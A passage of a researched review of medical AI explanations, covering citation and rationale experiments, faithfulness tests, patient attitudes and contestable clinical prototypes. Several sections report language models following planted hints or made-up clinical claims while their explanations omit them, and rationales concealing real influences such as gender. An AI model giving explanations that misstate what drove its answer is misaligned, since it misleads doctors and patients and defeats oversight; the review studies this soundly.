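The physicians decided which citations were supportive, so the researchers did not assign support at random, and the physicians gave their ratings after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who was unsure of their own choice may have read a vague passage as supportive, and one already persuaded may have looked for confirmation. Some questions may also have had a wrong option so close to the right one that the passage seemed to support it and the physician was already considering it. In each case, physicians would switch more often when they saw a citation as supportive, even if the citation did not cause the switch.

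Chanda and colleagues suspect that citations have an effect of their own, because they make a wrong answer look well founded. They cite earlier work in which citations raised people's trust in an answer even when the citations were chosen at random. The idea is plausible but needs a direct test. They propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, passages that only cover the same topic, passages that contradict the answer, or no passages.

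Much of the risk probably comes from cited passages that cover the same topic as the answer but do not support it. A passage about the right disease and drug can easily look like proof without containing the fact that settles the question.

### Was it a mistake to trust supportive citations?

CORA's answers were right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question thought at least one citation supported the answer, compared with 65.8% when they saw no support.

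The table also shows how often physicians would have been right to switch to CORA's answer. It covers the cases in which either CORA or the physician was right at first, but not both. When physicians saw support, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%). When they saw none, CORA was right in 50 of 75 (67%), but they rarely switched.

Across all decisions, physicians would have scored 87.5% if they had always followed CORA, about 5 points more than they did. Their 92% resistance to unsupported answers lost them more right answers than it saved. This result depends on the particular AI and questions, and it would reverse if CORA were wrong more often than the physicians.

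A good average does not help a patient whose doctor drops a correct diagnosis. Citations that looked supportive made CORA's answers more reliable as a group, but they did not indicate which answers were in the minority that were wrong, and doctors most need a warning about those.

These numbers could be different in practice because of how the experiment was designed. Physicians had to rate every passage before they could continue, while a doctor in a clinic can ignore a link. CORA highlighted the relevant sentences for the physicians. The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook, and a respected name might have made a passage more persuasive. They used only the 45.5% of the original questions for which CORA classified the evidence it found as sufficient.

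*Application of Large Language Models in Chronic Disease Care*, a systematic review, describes a German randomised study of a urology tool that cites its sources. Physicians trusted the tool more than ChatGPT, and it scored 84% for verifiability, compared with 35% for ChatGPT. The study measured physicians' assessments of the answers, so it doesn't show whether they caught the wrong ones.

CORA's answers in the experiment came from Llama-4 Scout, an open model that a hospital can run on its own computers but that is considerably weaker than the best commercial models. On questions based on case reports published since the start of 2025, CORA was right 62.2% of the time with Llama 4 and 80.5% with GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. A stronger model would lead doctors into fewer errors, but the experiment doesn't show whether its remaining errors would be easier or harder to spot.

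### Testing whether the stated reasons matter

Neither experiment tested whether the explanations were faithful to the model. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested this for six models with 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam:

1. Ask the model for an answer and the clinical concepts behind it.
2. Remove one of those concepts from the question and leave the rest as it was.
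3. Ask again and record whether the answer changes.
4. Put the concept back and repeat with the next one.
5. Divide the number of concepts whose removal changed the answer by the number cited.

One question described a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. Her mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol problems. GPT-4o-mini answered that further tests would show low parathyroid hormone, a result of DiGeorge syndrome, and gave five reasons.

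| Reason the model gave | Answer after its removal |
| --- | --- |
| Unusual physical features | Same |
| Heart defect | Different |
| Mother's substance use | Same |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Different |
| Underactive parathyroid glands | Different |

The score is 3 ÷ 5 = 60%. Across all the models and questions the average was 23.3%, so removing a stated reason usually made no difference to the answer. The average was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues take this as a sign that models often reach the right answer by a shortcut and add plausible reasons afterwards.

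Another explanation is that a typical exam question contains several clues to the same diagnosis, such as fast breathing and low blood oxygen in the earlier example, so removing one may change nothing even if the model used it. Correct answers would then get low scores because the evidence for them is strong, while a wrong answer given with low confidence might change after any edit.

Some of the changes may also be noise. When the researchers reworded the newborn's case without changing the facts, GPT-4o-mini gave a different answer to one of the three new versions. It is unclear what they removed in the last two rows, since DiGeorge syndrome and underactive parathyroid glands are conclusions about the baby, not findings in the paper's summary of the case.

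### A more sensitive test

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, avoid part of this problem by asking each question 50 times. This shows whether removing a fact makes an answer less likely, even if it remains the most common one. They then compare two numbers for every fact in the question: how much its removal shifts the distribution of answers, and how often the explanations mention it as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two:

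faithfulness = correlation (effect of each fact on the answers, how often explanations cite it)

A score of 1 means that a model's explanations cite facts in proportion to their influence on its answers, and 0 means that there is no linear relation between the two. On 30 medical exam questions, three older models scored 0.50 (GPT-3.5), 0.34 (GPT-4o) and 0.30 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). The 90% intervals overlap heavily, so this order could be due to chance.

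One question described a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, denied being underweight and refused hospital meals. Her mental state on arrival influenced Claude's choice of long-term treatment the most, with an effect of 0.32. Claude never mentioned it in its explanations, but always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. A doctor who read the explanations would have been misled about which facts the answer depended on.

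In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that ran the mole experiment, deleted, swapped or changed steps in the rationales of 14 models and let each model continue from there. The typical model's accuracy barely changed. The typical open model also did no worse when it answered without writing out any reasoning.

The researchers also edited the questions. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", for instance, a small Llama model still wrote about acute mountain sickness and recommended the same drug. In 72.9% of such edits, the rationale did not reflect the change and the answer stayed the same. Two clinicians checked a sample of the edits and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the worry is less about the answers than about how often the rationales failed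 to reflect a clinical detail. The 72.9% figure comes only from open models, mostly small ones with 7 to 14 billion parameters, because the researchers had not saved the rationales of the three commercial models they tested.

### Influences that the explanation leaves out

Tests on newer models have mostly checked whether their explanations leave out reasons behind their answers. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 medical exam questions and added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." When the hint was wrong, the models chose the hinted option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Explanations from GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude's explanations mentioned it in 51% of cases, but Claude followed it about as often as the others.

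Similarly, a doctor may enter a mistaken diagnosis in a hospital record, and colleagues may copy it from note to note until it looks like established history. A language model that reads the record could repeat the diagnosis and justify it from the patient's symptoms, which would give the next doctor no reason to suspect the old note.

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, studied this risk with 8,627 questions and three models, including GPT-5.4. They added either a made-up clinical claim that favoured a wrong option or a bare statement that the option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the made-up claim and 49% of the time after the bare statement. The bare statement raised its choice of that option by 71 percentage points when it came from an authority, but by only 4 points when it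 came from the patient.

The researchers checked whether GPT-5.4's visible answers to a subset of 1,153 questions mentioned the added sentence. The answers omitted the made-up claim in 52% of cases and the bare statement in 87%. Of the answers that omitted the bare statement, 61% had adopted it. When the bare statement was added, GPT-5.4 therefore gave the planted wrong answer without mentioning the statement in about 53% of cases (0.87 × 0.61).

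Many current models write a long working text, called a reasoning trace, before giving the user a shorter answer. The two open models in the study mentioned the added sentence in 81% to 98% of their traces, far more often than in their visible answers. Linzmayer and Elhadad used another model to detect answers that outside information had swayed. It detected up to 78% of them from traces but no more than 32% from visible answers, with false alarms on 5% of normal answers. The 78% is probably optimistic, because the researchers wrote the detecting model's instructions after studying the same data. Companies with the most capable models usually withhold the full trace, so a hospital using those models would have to rely on the visible answer.

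### What an unfaithful rationale is still good for

Xu and colleagues call a rationale decorative if it does not drive the answer, and unfaithful if it also misdescribes what did. Either kind can still be medically correct, and a doctor can use it much as they would a textbook paragraph. In the newborn's case, the rationale connects the baby's features with DiGeorge syndrome and low parathyroid hormone. The doctor can examine the baby, measure the hormone and decide whether the connection holds, whatever led GPT-4o-mini to its answer. A rationale can also remind a doctor of a diagnosis they had not considered. The gain in accuracy that Spitzer and colleagues found could therefore be real even if none of the rationales were faithful.

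An unfaithful rationale can't reliably show whether the model would do well on the next patient or whether a bias affected its answer. In an example from outside medicine, Matton and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, character and age but never gender.

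This limits how well a doctor can contest an answer by disputing its stated reasons. Refuting a reason may show that the argument is bad, but the answer may have come from something else, such as an old note in the record. If a doctor suspects that a particular fact is wrong or has too much influence, it is safer to correct or remove it and run the case again. Both the original and the edited case need several runs, because a single changed answer could be due to chance.

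## What do patients and other laypeople make of explanations?

A doctor can check a language model's rationale against their training and the patient in front of them. Most patients can't, so the rationale may be the only medical argument they have. The most detailed evidence on this difference comes from the skin experiments by Xu and colleagues, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives main figures for the published article that match those in the 2025 preprint.

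The 623 laypeople first read a short tutorial on recognising melanoma. Each then judged 12 photographs, half of melanomas and half of harmless moles, split equally between lighter and darker skin. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the four displays described at the start, which showed the AI's prediction with either its confidence, a heat map, similar cases or written reasons.

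They also randomly assigned people to a human-first or an AI-first design. In the AI-first design, people made a second decision after the AI's output disappeared.

### Written reasons made laypeople follow the AI more

In the human-first design, laypeople's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% after they saw the AI's output. Nearly all of the gain came from fewer false alarms on harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 percentage points. Accuracy on melanomas rose by 0.5 points, which is well within chance, so the AI did not clearly help people find more cancers.

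| Display | Laypeople, all cases | Laypeople, AI right | Laypeople, AI wrong | Physicians, all cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 | +25.8 |
| With heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 | +21.6 |
| With similar cases | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 | +21.0 |
| With written reasons | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 | +17.7 |

Written reasons brought laypeople the largest gain in accuracy when the AI was right and the largest loss when it was wrong, but neither result on its own differed significantly from that of the bare prediction (p = 0.183 and p = 0.108). The change in accuracy when the AI was right exceeded the change when it was wrong by 34.5 percentage points with written reasons and by 23.2 with the bare prediction, a significant difference (p = 0.032). This is reasonable evidence that written reasons made people depend more on the AI, but weaker evidence about the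 size of the gain or the loss.

Whether that dependence is good for people is mostly a question of how often the AI is right. Compared with the bare prediction, written reasons added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If *p* is the share of cases the AI gets right, then:

net effect of written reasons = 4.8 × p − 6.5 × (1 − p)

With the AI right 83.3% of the time, as here, this comes to +2.9 points, which is also not a significant difference. It falls to zero when the AI is right about 58% of the time, and below that the written reasons do harm. (This assumes that people would behave the same way with a worse AI, which they might not.)

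The loss looks larger than the gain partly because of laypeople's starting accuracy. If their unaided accuracy was about 70%, both on cases the AI got right and on cases it got wrong, a gain of 13.4 points means they corrected about 44% of their wrong answers. A loss of 21.1 points means they gave up about 30% of their right ones. The larger loss therefore doesn't necessarily mean they were more willing to believe the AI when it was wrong.

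The written reasons always supported the AI's label, because GPT-4V only had to justify it. Xu and colleagues told GPT-4V to list only criteria it was certain of, and they acknowledge that their prompt may have made the text sound more confident.

Laypeople also had trouble judging the quality of explanations. When the AI was right but dermatologists had rated its explanation as poor, people gained about 11 points more from written explanations than from heat maps and about 9 points more than from similar cases. The formats did not differ significantly when the explanations were good. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a report for MIT, goes further, describing non-experts as more convinced by vague or generic explanations. The preprint supports only the narrower claim that a poor explanation put people off less when it was written.

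### Did physicians resist wrong advice?

The 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They saw photographs of rashes and other skin conditions and typed as many as three possible diagnoses for each. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI and 33.0% with it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed with any of the four displays.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians were resilient because they could check the AI against their own knowledge. This may be true, but the experiment is a weak test of it because the physicians had so few right answers to abandon. Each saw an average of 2.5 cases with a wrong prediction. At 11.5% accuracy, that comes to fewer than one right answer for every three physicians. Even if they had abandoned all of them, their accuracy on these cases would have fallen by only 11.5 points, about half the drop among laypeople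 who saw written reasons.

Accuracy also can't show whether a physician replaced one wrong diagnosis with another. If a physician first typed "psoriasis" for a case of Lyme disease and changed it to the AI's equally wrong "eczema", the AI misled them but their score stayed at zero.

Physicians seem to have been open to the AI's suggestions, judging by their second and third diagnoses. With AI, the right diagnosis was first on their list in 33.0% of cases, but somewhere on the list in about 60%, up from 16.1% without AI. Physicians evidently often added the AI's suggestion below their own first choice. They may have added wrong suggestions there too, which would not have lowered their score but could lead to an unnecessary test in a clinic.

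Physicians gained least from written reasons and most from the bare prediction, the reverse of the pattern in laypeople. The 8.1-point difference between the two was not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that written reasons were worse for physicians. The size of their overall gain also depended on the researchers' selection of cases, which they chose so that the AI would be correct on about 79% of them. In testing, the model's balanced accuracy on the four main diseases was only 47.8%.

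In other experiments, doctors were much easier to mislead. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, for example, radiologists reading chest X-rays did far worse when the advice was wrong than when it was right. To compare physicians with laypeople fairly, researchers could give both groups the same task of telling melanomas from moles.

### What the medical students add

Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, so both groups faced equally difficult cases. They labelled participants "deferential" if those participants were wrong on every case that the AI got wrong. After adjustment for experience and other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (p = 0.037). It was 7.3 percentage points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease (p = 0.005).

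This is better evidence that expertise matters than the comparison with laypeople, but the label doesn't separate deference from ordinary mistakes. A layperson who ignored the AI and was right 70% of the time would get two such cases wrong about 9% of the time, compared with about 78% for a physician who ignored it and was right 11.5% of the time. Most physicians could therefore get the label without deferring to the AI, and students who knew less dermatology would get it even more often.

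The same problem also affects the study's finding that the most deferential people were the least accurate without AI. Among laypeople, those labeled most deferential were 65.8% accurate without AI, compared with 72.5% for the rest. Some of this gap results from the definition, since weak performers are more likely to get the AI's wrong cases wrong even without deferring to it.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, describes resilience as rising directly with clinical experience. The pattern in the preprint's supplement is less regular. Compared with participants who had 1 to 3 years of experience, those with 10 to 20 years were less likely to be deferential, but those with 5 to 10 years or more than 20 did not differ significantly.

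### Confidence

An explanation that doesn't improve accuracy could still be useful if it helped people know when they were likely to be wrong. Xu and colleagues tested this by correlating participants' confidence with their accuracy. Among physicians, the correlation was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with written reasons, a significant difference (p = 0.018). Written reasons also did better than the other displays on cases where the AI was wrong.

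The result was the opposite for laypeople. When the AI was wrong, their confidence matched their accuracy less well if they saw written reasons than if they saw the other displays (p < 0.001). A fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis may make people surer of it, and so less inclined to ask a doctor.

The benefit for physicians is promising, but the evidence for it is limited. A correlation shows whether more confident physicians were also more accurate, but not whether physicians were over- or underconfident overall. Physicians who were 80% sure on average but right a third of the time could still produce a high correlation. The groups were also small, with 153 physicians divided among eight combinations of display and order, or about 19 in each.

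### Seeing the AI's answer first

The order made a large difference to the first decision because people in the AI-first design had already seen the AI's output. By the second decision, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Laypeople's final accuracy differed by 0.5 points between the two orders (p = 0.650) and physicians' by 2.0 points (p = 0.572).

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, because seeing the AI's first seemed to make people more deferential. The share of deferential participants was 8.4 percentage points higher on average among laypeople and 19.0 points higher among physicians given written reasons. Columbia DBMI presents the effect on physicians as one of the main findings. But neither increase was statistically significant, and the increase among physicians amounts to about four people in a group of about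 19.

Asking doctors to think before they see the AI's answer may still be sensible, but this experiment is not strong evidence for it. It takes little effort when the case is a photograph of a rash, and it keeps a record of what the doctor first thought.

### What patients say they want

Patients like the idea of explanations. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries during 2023. Of those who answered the question, 70.2% preferred an explainable AI even if it was somewhat less accurate. Most (72.9%) wanted doctors and AI to make diagnoses together, with the doctor having the final say, and 4.4% wanted the AI to diagnose on its own.

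The survey did not show patients any explanations, so their answers are about explanations in general. Patients who prefer an explainable AI may expect its explanations to reveal its mistakes. The written explanations in the skin experiment did not do this for laypeople, who did worst with them when the AI was wrong. Patients would be worse off giving up accuracy for an explanation that makes the remaining errors harder to notice.

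Patients who rated their health worst were the most sceptical. Among the 199 who described their health as very poor, 56% had a negative view of AI in medicine, compared with 7% of those in very good health. Studies of healthy volunteers may therefore overstate how favourably the people most affected by such tools would view them.

Patients may want facts about the tool as a whole more than reasons for one output. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026), Zhu, Stroud and colleagues tested labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The 340 US volunteers compared 16 pairs of labels, picking from each the device they would trust more and the one they would be more likely to use.

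| Change to the label | Effect on trust (points) | Effect on willingness to use (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mentions regulatory approval | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| High accuracy instead of low | +16.6 | +14.9 |
| Mentions that a clinician checks the results | +15.5 | +17.9 |
| Mentions benefit over usual care | +14.1 | +15.6 |
| Data sharing is opt-in instead of opt-out | +9.0 | +10.9 |
| Mentions endorsement by experts | +7.3 | +9.0 |
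| External validation instead of internal | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| Proactive safety checks instead of reactive | +0.1 | +0.7 |

Some of these items, such as the system's accuracy and the clinician's role, resemble the information that Ploug and Holm think a patient needs to contest a diagnosis. But only half the rows compare a statement with no statement, while the others compare two versions of a statement. The last row compares two kinds of safety check. The choice between them made no detectable difference, but this doesn't show that patients are indifferent to safety.

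The small effect of external validation is more worrying. External validation, which means testing a device on patients from elsewhere, is one of the best signs that the device will work for someone new. Patients who don't know this have little reason to value external validation, so the label may need to explain why it matters.

Patients also care about how the doctor uses the AI. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026), Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues asked 489 people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. The doctor used no AI in one version, AI that highlighted features in the eye images in another, and AI that also suggested a diagnosis in a third. On a seven-point scale, trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.28 without AI, 5.37 with highlighting, and 5.00 when the AI also suggested a diagnosis. People said they were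 about equally likely to follow the doctor's advice in all three versions.

In a second experiment, with 570 people, trust was lower only when the doctor looked at the images and the AI's suggestion together, not when the doctor made an independent assessment first. Having the doctor assess first may therefore reassure patients, even if its effect on diagnostic accuracy is unclear. However, the participants were about 25 on average, and older patients with eye disease may react differently.

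### Testing what people understand

Most of these studies measured what people liked, not what they understood. In the label experiment, participants rated the label as easy to understand in 84% of responses, but Zhu and colleagues did not test whether they could use the information. One result suggests that some could not, since high accuracy raised trust by 22 points among people who were good at reading health information but by only 11 points among those who were less good at it. The second group may have cared less about accuracy, but it seems more likely that they had more trouble understanding the numbers.

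Schaffernak and colleagues used a simple comprehension check after the imagined visits, asking participants whether the doctor had used AI and for what. In the second experiment, they also asked those whose doctor used AI whether the doctor had given an opinion before looking at the AI's output. They excluded 189 of the 850 respondents (22%) for getting one of these questions wrong. This makes sense when testing how a description affects people who have taken it in. But if a fifth of mostly young and well-educated readers missed or forgot how the doctor used AI, many patients would probably miss it in a real consultation.

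A third approach is to test whether AI helps people identify what is wrong with them. According to Healio's *AI app use increased patient understanding of skin conditions*, the Google researcher Rory Sayres reported that people who used an AI app were significantly better at naming conditions that matched. Sayres expects this to help them talk to their doctors. But a person can name a condition by copying the app's answer. To test whether people understand the reasons for that answer, researchers could ask them what would have changed it, or show them several explanations and ask which one does not fit the photograph.

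### When the radiologist disagrees with the AI

Patients increasingly see an AI's opinion as well as their doctor's, and the two may conflict. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay (2025) asked 1,606 US adults to imagine having a scan for lung cancer. Participants read a report of the results and a transcript of a follow-up conversation, then chose between another scan in six months and more testing immediately.

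| Who recommended what | Chose immediate testing | Followed the radiologist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologist alone: wait | 37% | 63% |
| Radiologist and AI: wait | 37% | 63% |
| Radiologist: wait; AI: test now | 52% | 48% |
| Radiologist: test now; AI: wait | 64% | 64% |

The AI's assessment made no difference when it agreed with the radiologist's. When the AI's assessment was more serious than the radiologist's, more than half of participants chose the test that the radiologist had advised against. Participants in this group also rated the radiologist lower, at 6.8 out of 10, compared with about 7.5 in the other groups, including the one where the radiologist's assessment was the more serious.

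People seem to have leaned towards whichever opinion was more cautious, and to have given the radiologist's opinion more weight than the AI's. Compared with the first row, a recommendation to test now raised the share choosing immediate testing by 27 points when it came from the radiologist and by 15 when it came from the AI.

This is still a problem for a radiologist who thinks the AI has raised a false alarm. Overriding the AI may be medically right, but the patient may want the test anyway, which would bring cost and radiation. A good explanation of the disagreement might help, but the experiment didn't compare explanations. Madanay recommends doing that as the next step.

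The same conflict can arise when patients consult a chatbot before seeing a doctor. Digital Health Insights cites a poll by the health research organisation KFF in which one in three people reported using AI chatbots for health advice. Columbia DBMI warns that patients may arrive convinced of a chatbot's wrong diagnosis and that the doctor will have to talk them out of it. This is plausible, but the skin experiment did not test how firmly people hold on to such a diagnosis, because no participant went on to see a doctor. Madanay's result suggests that this may depend on whether the chatbot's assessment is more or less alarming than the doctor's.

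### Few studies of patients deciding about their own care

Almost none of this evidence comes from patients making decisions about themselves. Xu and colleagues showed people photographs of strangers' skin. Participants in the experiments on lung scans, eye doctors and smartwatch labels responded to imagined situations, and those who tested the TAIGHA trust scale read descriptions of symptoms. Of these six studies, only the survey by Busch and colleagues recruited people because they were hospital patients, and those patients answered questions about their attitudes rather than about a decision in their own care.

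A person worried about their own mole may behave quite differently from the laypeople in the skin experiment. They have more reason to read carefully, but they may also be frightened and look for reassurance. They can watch the mole for changes or show it to someone else. With a chatbot, they can also ask what else it might be, whereas the laypeople in the experiment got one short argument for one answer.

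A layperson also has only to decide whether to have the mole examined, not to diagnose melanoma. If the AI wrongly alarms someone, they will probably see a doctor, who can correct the mistake, but if it wrongly reassures them, they may stay at home with a growing cancer. The skin experiment counted both errors equally, so its accuracy figures can't show how much harm a persuasive explanation would do. A more useful experiment would enrol people with a new mole, give them the AI's answer with or without reasons, and record who went to a doctor and what the doctor found.

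## What has been learned from clinical systems built to be contested?

In most experiments so far, people could read an explanation and then accept or reject the AI's answer, but they had no way to object to it. A few research groups have designed clinical systems specifically to make objections easier.

### A tool that therapists could dispute

The psychotherapy software of Hirsch and colleagues scored therapists on how they handled their sessions. *Heart2Mind* (Nguyen, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a therapist could read an explanation of a score, trace it back to the session transcript, and record a disagreement or add context that the software had missed. For example, if the software marked a therapist down for long silences, the therapist could find the passage in the transcript and note that the client was crying.

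Such a note helps if a supervisor later looks at the score, but it doesn't necessarily change the score or stop the software from repeating the mistake in the next session. Hirsch and colleagues used the tool to illustrate a design principle, not to test whether therapists' objections were right.

*Designing for Contestation* (2021) distinguishes two design problems: helping experts challenge a tool they use, and helping people challenge decisions about themselves. The psychotherapy tool involved both, but the later clinical systems address only the first, letting clinicians challenge conclusions about patients without involving the patients.

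### Choosing the grounds for an objection

ConGaIT, a prototype dashboard for Parkinson's disease, gives objections more structure. A neural network uses ten seconds of walking data from force sensors under the patient's feet to predict their stage on the Hoehn and Yahr scale, a standard measure of Parkinson's progression. The screen marks the sensors and moments that most influenced the prediction, and GPT-4o writes a justification based on clinical rules.

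Nguyen and Do (2025), in *ConGaIT*, offer a clinician who doubts the prediction three grounds for objecting:

- factual error, meaning that the input is wrong, for example because a sensor slipped
- normative conflict, meaning that the prediction doesn't fit the clinical picture, for example a stage that involves poor balance in a patient who passes a balance test
- reasoning flaw, meaning that the explanation points to something implausible, such as a moment when the patient was standing still.

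GPT-4o responds with a justification, which the clinician can accept or contest again. The dashboard logs every exchange in a record that nobody can alter. *Motion2Meaning* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2025) presents the successor system, in which the clinician can also end the dispute by overriding the prediction.

These grounds would make the log more informative than a count of overrides. If most objections in a clinic cited factual errors, for instance, the clinic would know to check its sensors. But an objection produces only more text. If a sensor slipped, the clinician needs a new prediction from good data, and neither paper describes a way to get one as part of the dispute.

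Nguyen and Do gave ConGaIT 0.970 out of 1 on the Contestability Assessment Scale, the self-assessment by Moreira and colleagues. The example chest X-ray system scored 0.551. Nguyen and Do scored ConGaIT without input from clinicians. They rated some criteria by inspecting the system themselves, and used GPT-4 to simulate three clinicians, who rated ease of contestation 9 out of 10 and explanation quality 42 out of 50.

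The score also looks too high by the scale's own rules. ConGaIT got full marks for explainability, although it adds its explanations to a neural network afterwards. It also got full marks for auditing, although the paper describes only logs that an auditor could use. Giving it one point instead of two on each criterion would lower the score to 0.77.

### Using a mismatch between explanations as a warning

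Clinicians don't have time to challenge every output, so it would help to know which ones are doubtful. Heart2Mind and Motion2Meaning both look for doubtful outputs by comparing two explanations of the same prediction.

Heart2Mind predicts whether a person has schizophrenia or bipolar disorder from the intervals between heartbeats, which a chest strap records for at least 70 minutes. Both disorders are associated with changes in how the nervous system regulates the heart. Nguyen, Rahimi and colleagues, in a later version of *Heart2Mind*, explain how the comparison works:

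1. The software makes an attention map, which shows how much weight the neural network gave to each part of the recording while processing it.
2. It makes a gradient map of the parts that influenced the prediction most, much like the Grad-CAM heat maps for moles.
3. It rescales both maps to run from 0 to 1 and lines them up in time.
4. It calculates the difference between them at each point and marks every point where the difference is above 0.5.
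5. It joins marked points that are close together into regions and shows these to the user.

In symbols:

mismatch at time *t* = |attention(*t*) − gradient(*t*)|

Suppose a stretch of the recording scores 0.9 on the attention map and 0.2 on the gradient map. The mismatch is 0.7, so the software marks that stretch. The network gave it a lot of weight, but that part of the recording apparently had little influence on the prediction. The researchers treat this mismatch as a sign that the prediction may be unreliable.

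The researchers tested the method on recordings from 60 people, half of whom had one of the disorders. The network classified 54 correctly. Its correct predictions averaged less than one mismatched region, while its six wrong ones averaged more than seven. The researchers suggest reviewing any prediction with more than about five or six mismatched regions. This would flag some correct predictions, since at least one had seven.

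The difference is large, but the test probably overstates how well the method works. The researchers chose the 0.5 cut-off because it best separated right from wrong predictions in these same 60 people. They also appear to have used a single trained version of the network for all 60, in which case it had been trained on data from most of them. They had no recordings from another hospital to check the result on.

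Motion2Meaning does something similar for Parkinson's disease. It compares a Grad-CAM map with a map from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that starts from the network's score for the predicted stage and passes it back through the layers, so that each moment of the recording gets a share. The mismatch is then a percentage:

mismatch = time steps in mismatched regions ÷ all time steps

In 30 test cases, the average mismatch was 7.45% for wrong predictions and 1.56% for right ones. (These figures come from the paper's abstract. Its results section gives 7.56% and 1.45%.) In a ten-second recording, these mismatches amount to about three quarters of a second and a sixth of a second.

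Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the mismatch is a reliable sign of error. Six wrong predictions are too few to support that conclusion, and averages don't show how many errors a given cut-off would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. The network also outputs a confidence score, which might work just as well. In the paper's example of a correct prediction, the mismatch was 0.8% and the confidence was 82%, compared with 6.5% and 46% in its example of a wrong one. A clinician could have picked out the doubtful prediction from the confidence alone. The mismatch is worth adding only if it catches errors that the network makes with high confidence, which the researchers did not test.

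The method also has limits that more data would not remove. Two explanation methods can disagree even when both work as intended, as in the earlier example of fast breathing and low oxygen. They can also agree when the prediction is wrong. If a skin classifier relies on the rulers in photographs, both maps may highlight the ruler, and the mismatch would be close to zero.

### How many errors did the systems correct?

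In both systems, a language model receives the prediction, some standard measurements and the mismatched regions, then either keeps or changes the prediction. The researchers tested several language models for this task.

| System | Language model | Wrong predictions corrected | Right predictions overturned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart2Mind | Phi-4-mini | 1 of 6 | 0 of 54 |
| Heart2Mind | Llama 4 Maverick | 1 of 6 | 0 of 54 |
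| Heart2Mind | Gemma 3 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 54 |
| Motion2Meaning | Llama 4 Scout | 2 of 6 | 1 of 24 |
| Motion2Meaning | GPT-4o | 1 of 6 | 0 of 24 |

None of the models corrected more than half of the errors. Gemma did best, raising the number of correct predictions in Heart2Mind from 54 to 57 out of 60.

The Motion2Meaning paper describes a trade-off between its two models, with Llama more willing to revise a prediction and GPT-4o more cautious. In these 30 cases, both raised the number of correct predictions from 24 to 25. But the network was wrong in a fifth of these cases, compared with 11% of its full test set. At that lower error rate, Llama would correct about 3.7 predictions in every 100 (11 × 2/6) and wrongly change about 3.7 correct ones (89 × 1/24), so accuracy would not improve. This estimate is very rough, since the second figure depends on a single overturned case, but it shows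 why even rare mistakes by a reviewer matter when most predictions are already right.

The two models' reasons also show how easily the same evidence can support different answers. In one case, the network predicted stage 2.5 when the correct stage was 2. Both models identified that the patient's feet spent longer than normal on the ground. Llama classified the change as too small for stage 2.5 and corrected the prediction. GPT-4o attributed the change to the patient compensating for the disease and kept the wrong stage. A clinician who read only GPT-4o's reasons would probably have found them sensible.

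The researchers also checked how many of the numbers in the models' justifications matched numbers in the input, and found that 72% did for Llama and 75% for GPT-4o. The researchers describe the rest as minor hallucinations. Some may have been legitimate, such as a normal range from a guideline, but a clinician would have to check them.

More importantly, no clinician raised any of these challenges. The researchers gave the models no objection to consider, so the table shows how well an automatic second reviewer works, not how well the systems respond to a person. *Motion2Meaning* calls its measures human-centred, but all are calculated from the models' output, and two are readability formulas. The paper describes a study with neurologists as the essential next step.

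The models are also well behind those available in late 2026. A newer model might correct more errors, but it would have the same limited information about the patient.

### People using the Heart2Mind chatbot

Heart2Mind's developers did test their system on twelve people. Each participant looked at two heart recordings and made a first decision. They then saw the network's prediction and discussed the case with a chatbot running Gemma before making a final decision. The paper calls the participants experts but lists no clinicians among them. Seven worked in AI, two in biomedical engineering, two in human–computer interaction and one in cognitive psychology.

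Both recordings came from patients with one of the disorders. The network had classified one correctly and missed the other. Gemma gave the right answer for both.

| | Network right | Network wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participant right at first and at the end | 7 | 8 |
| Participant wrong at first, right at the end | 5 | 3 |
| Participant wrong at first and at the end | 0 | 1 |
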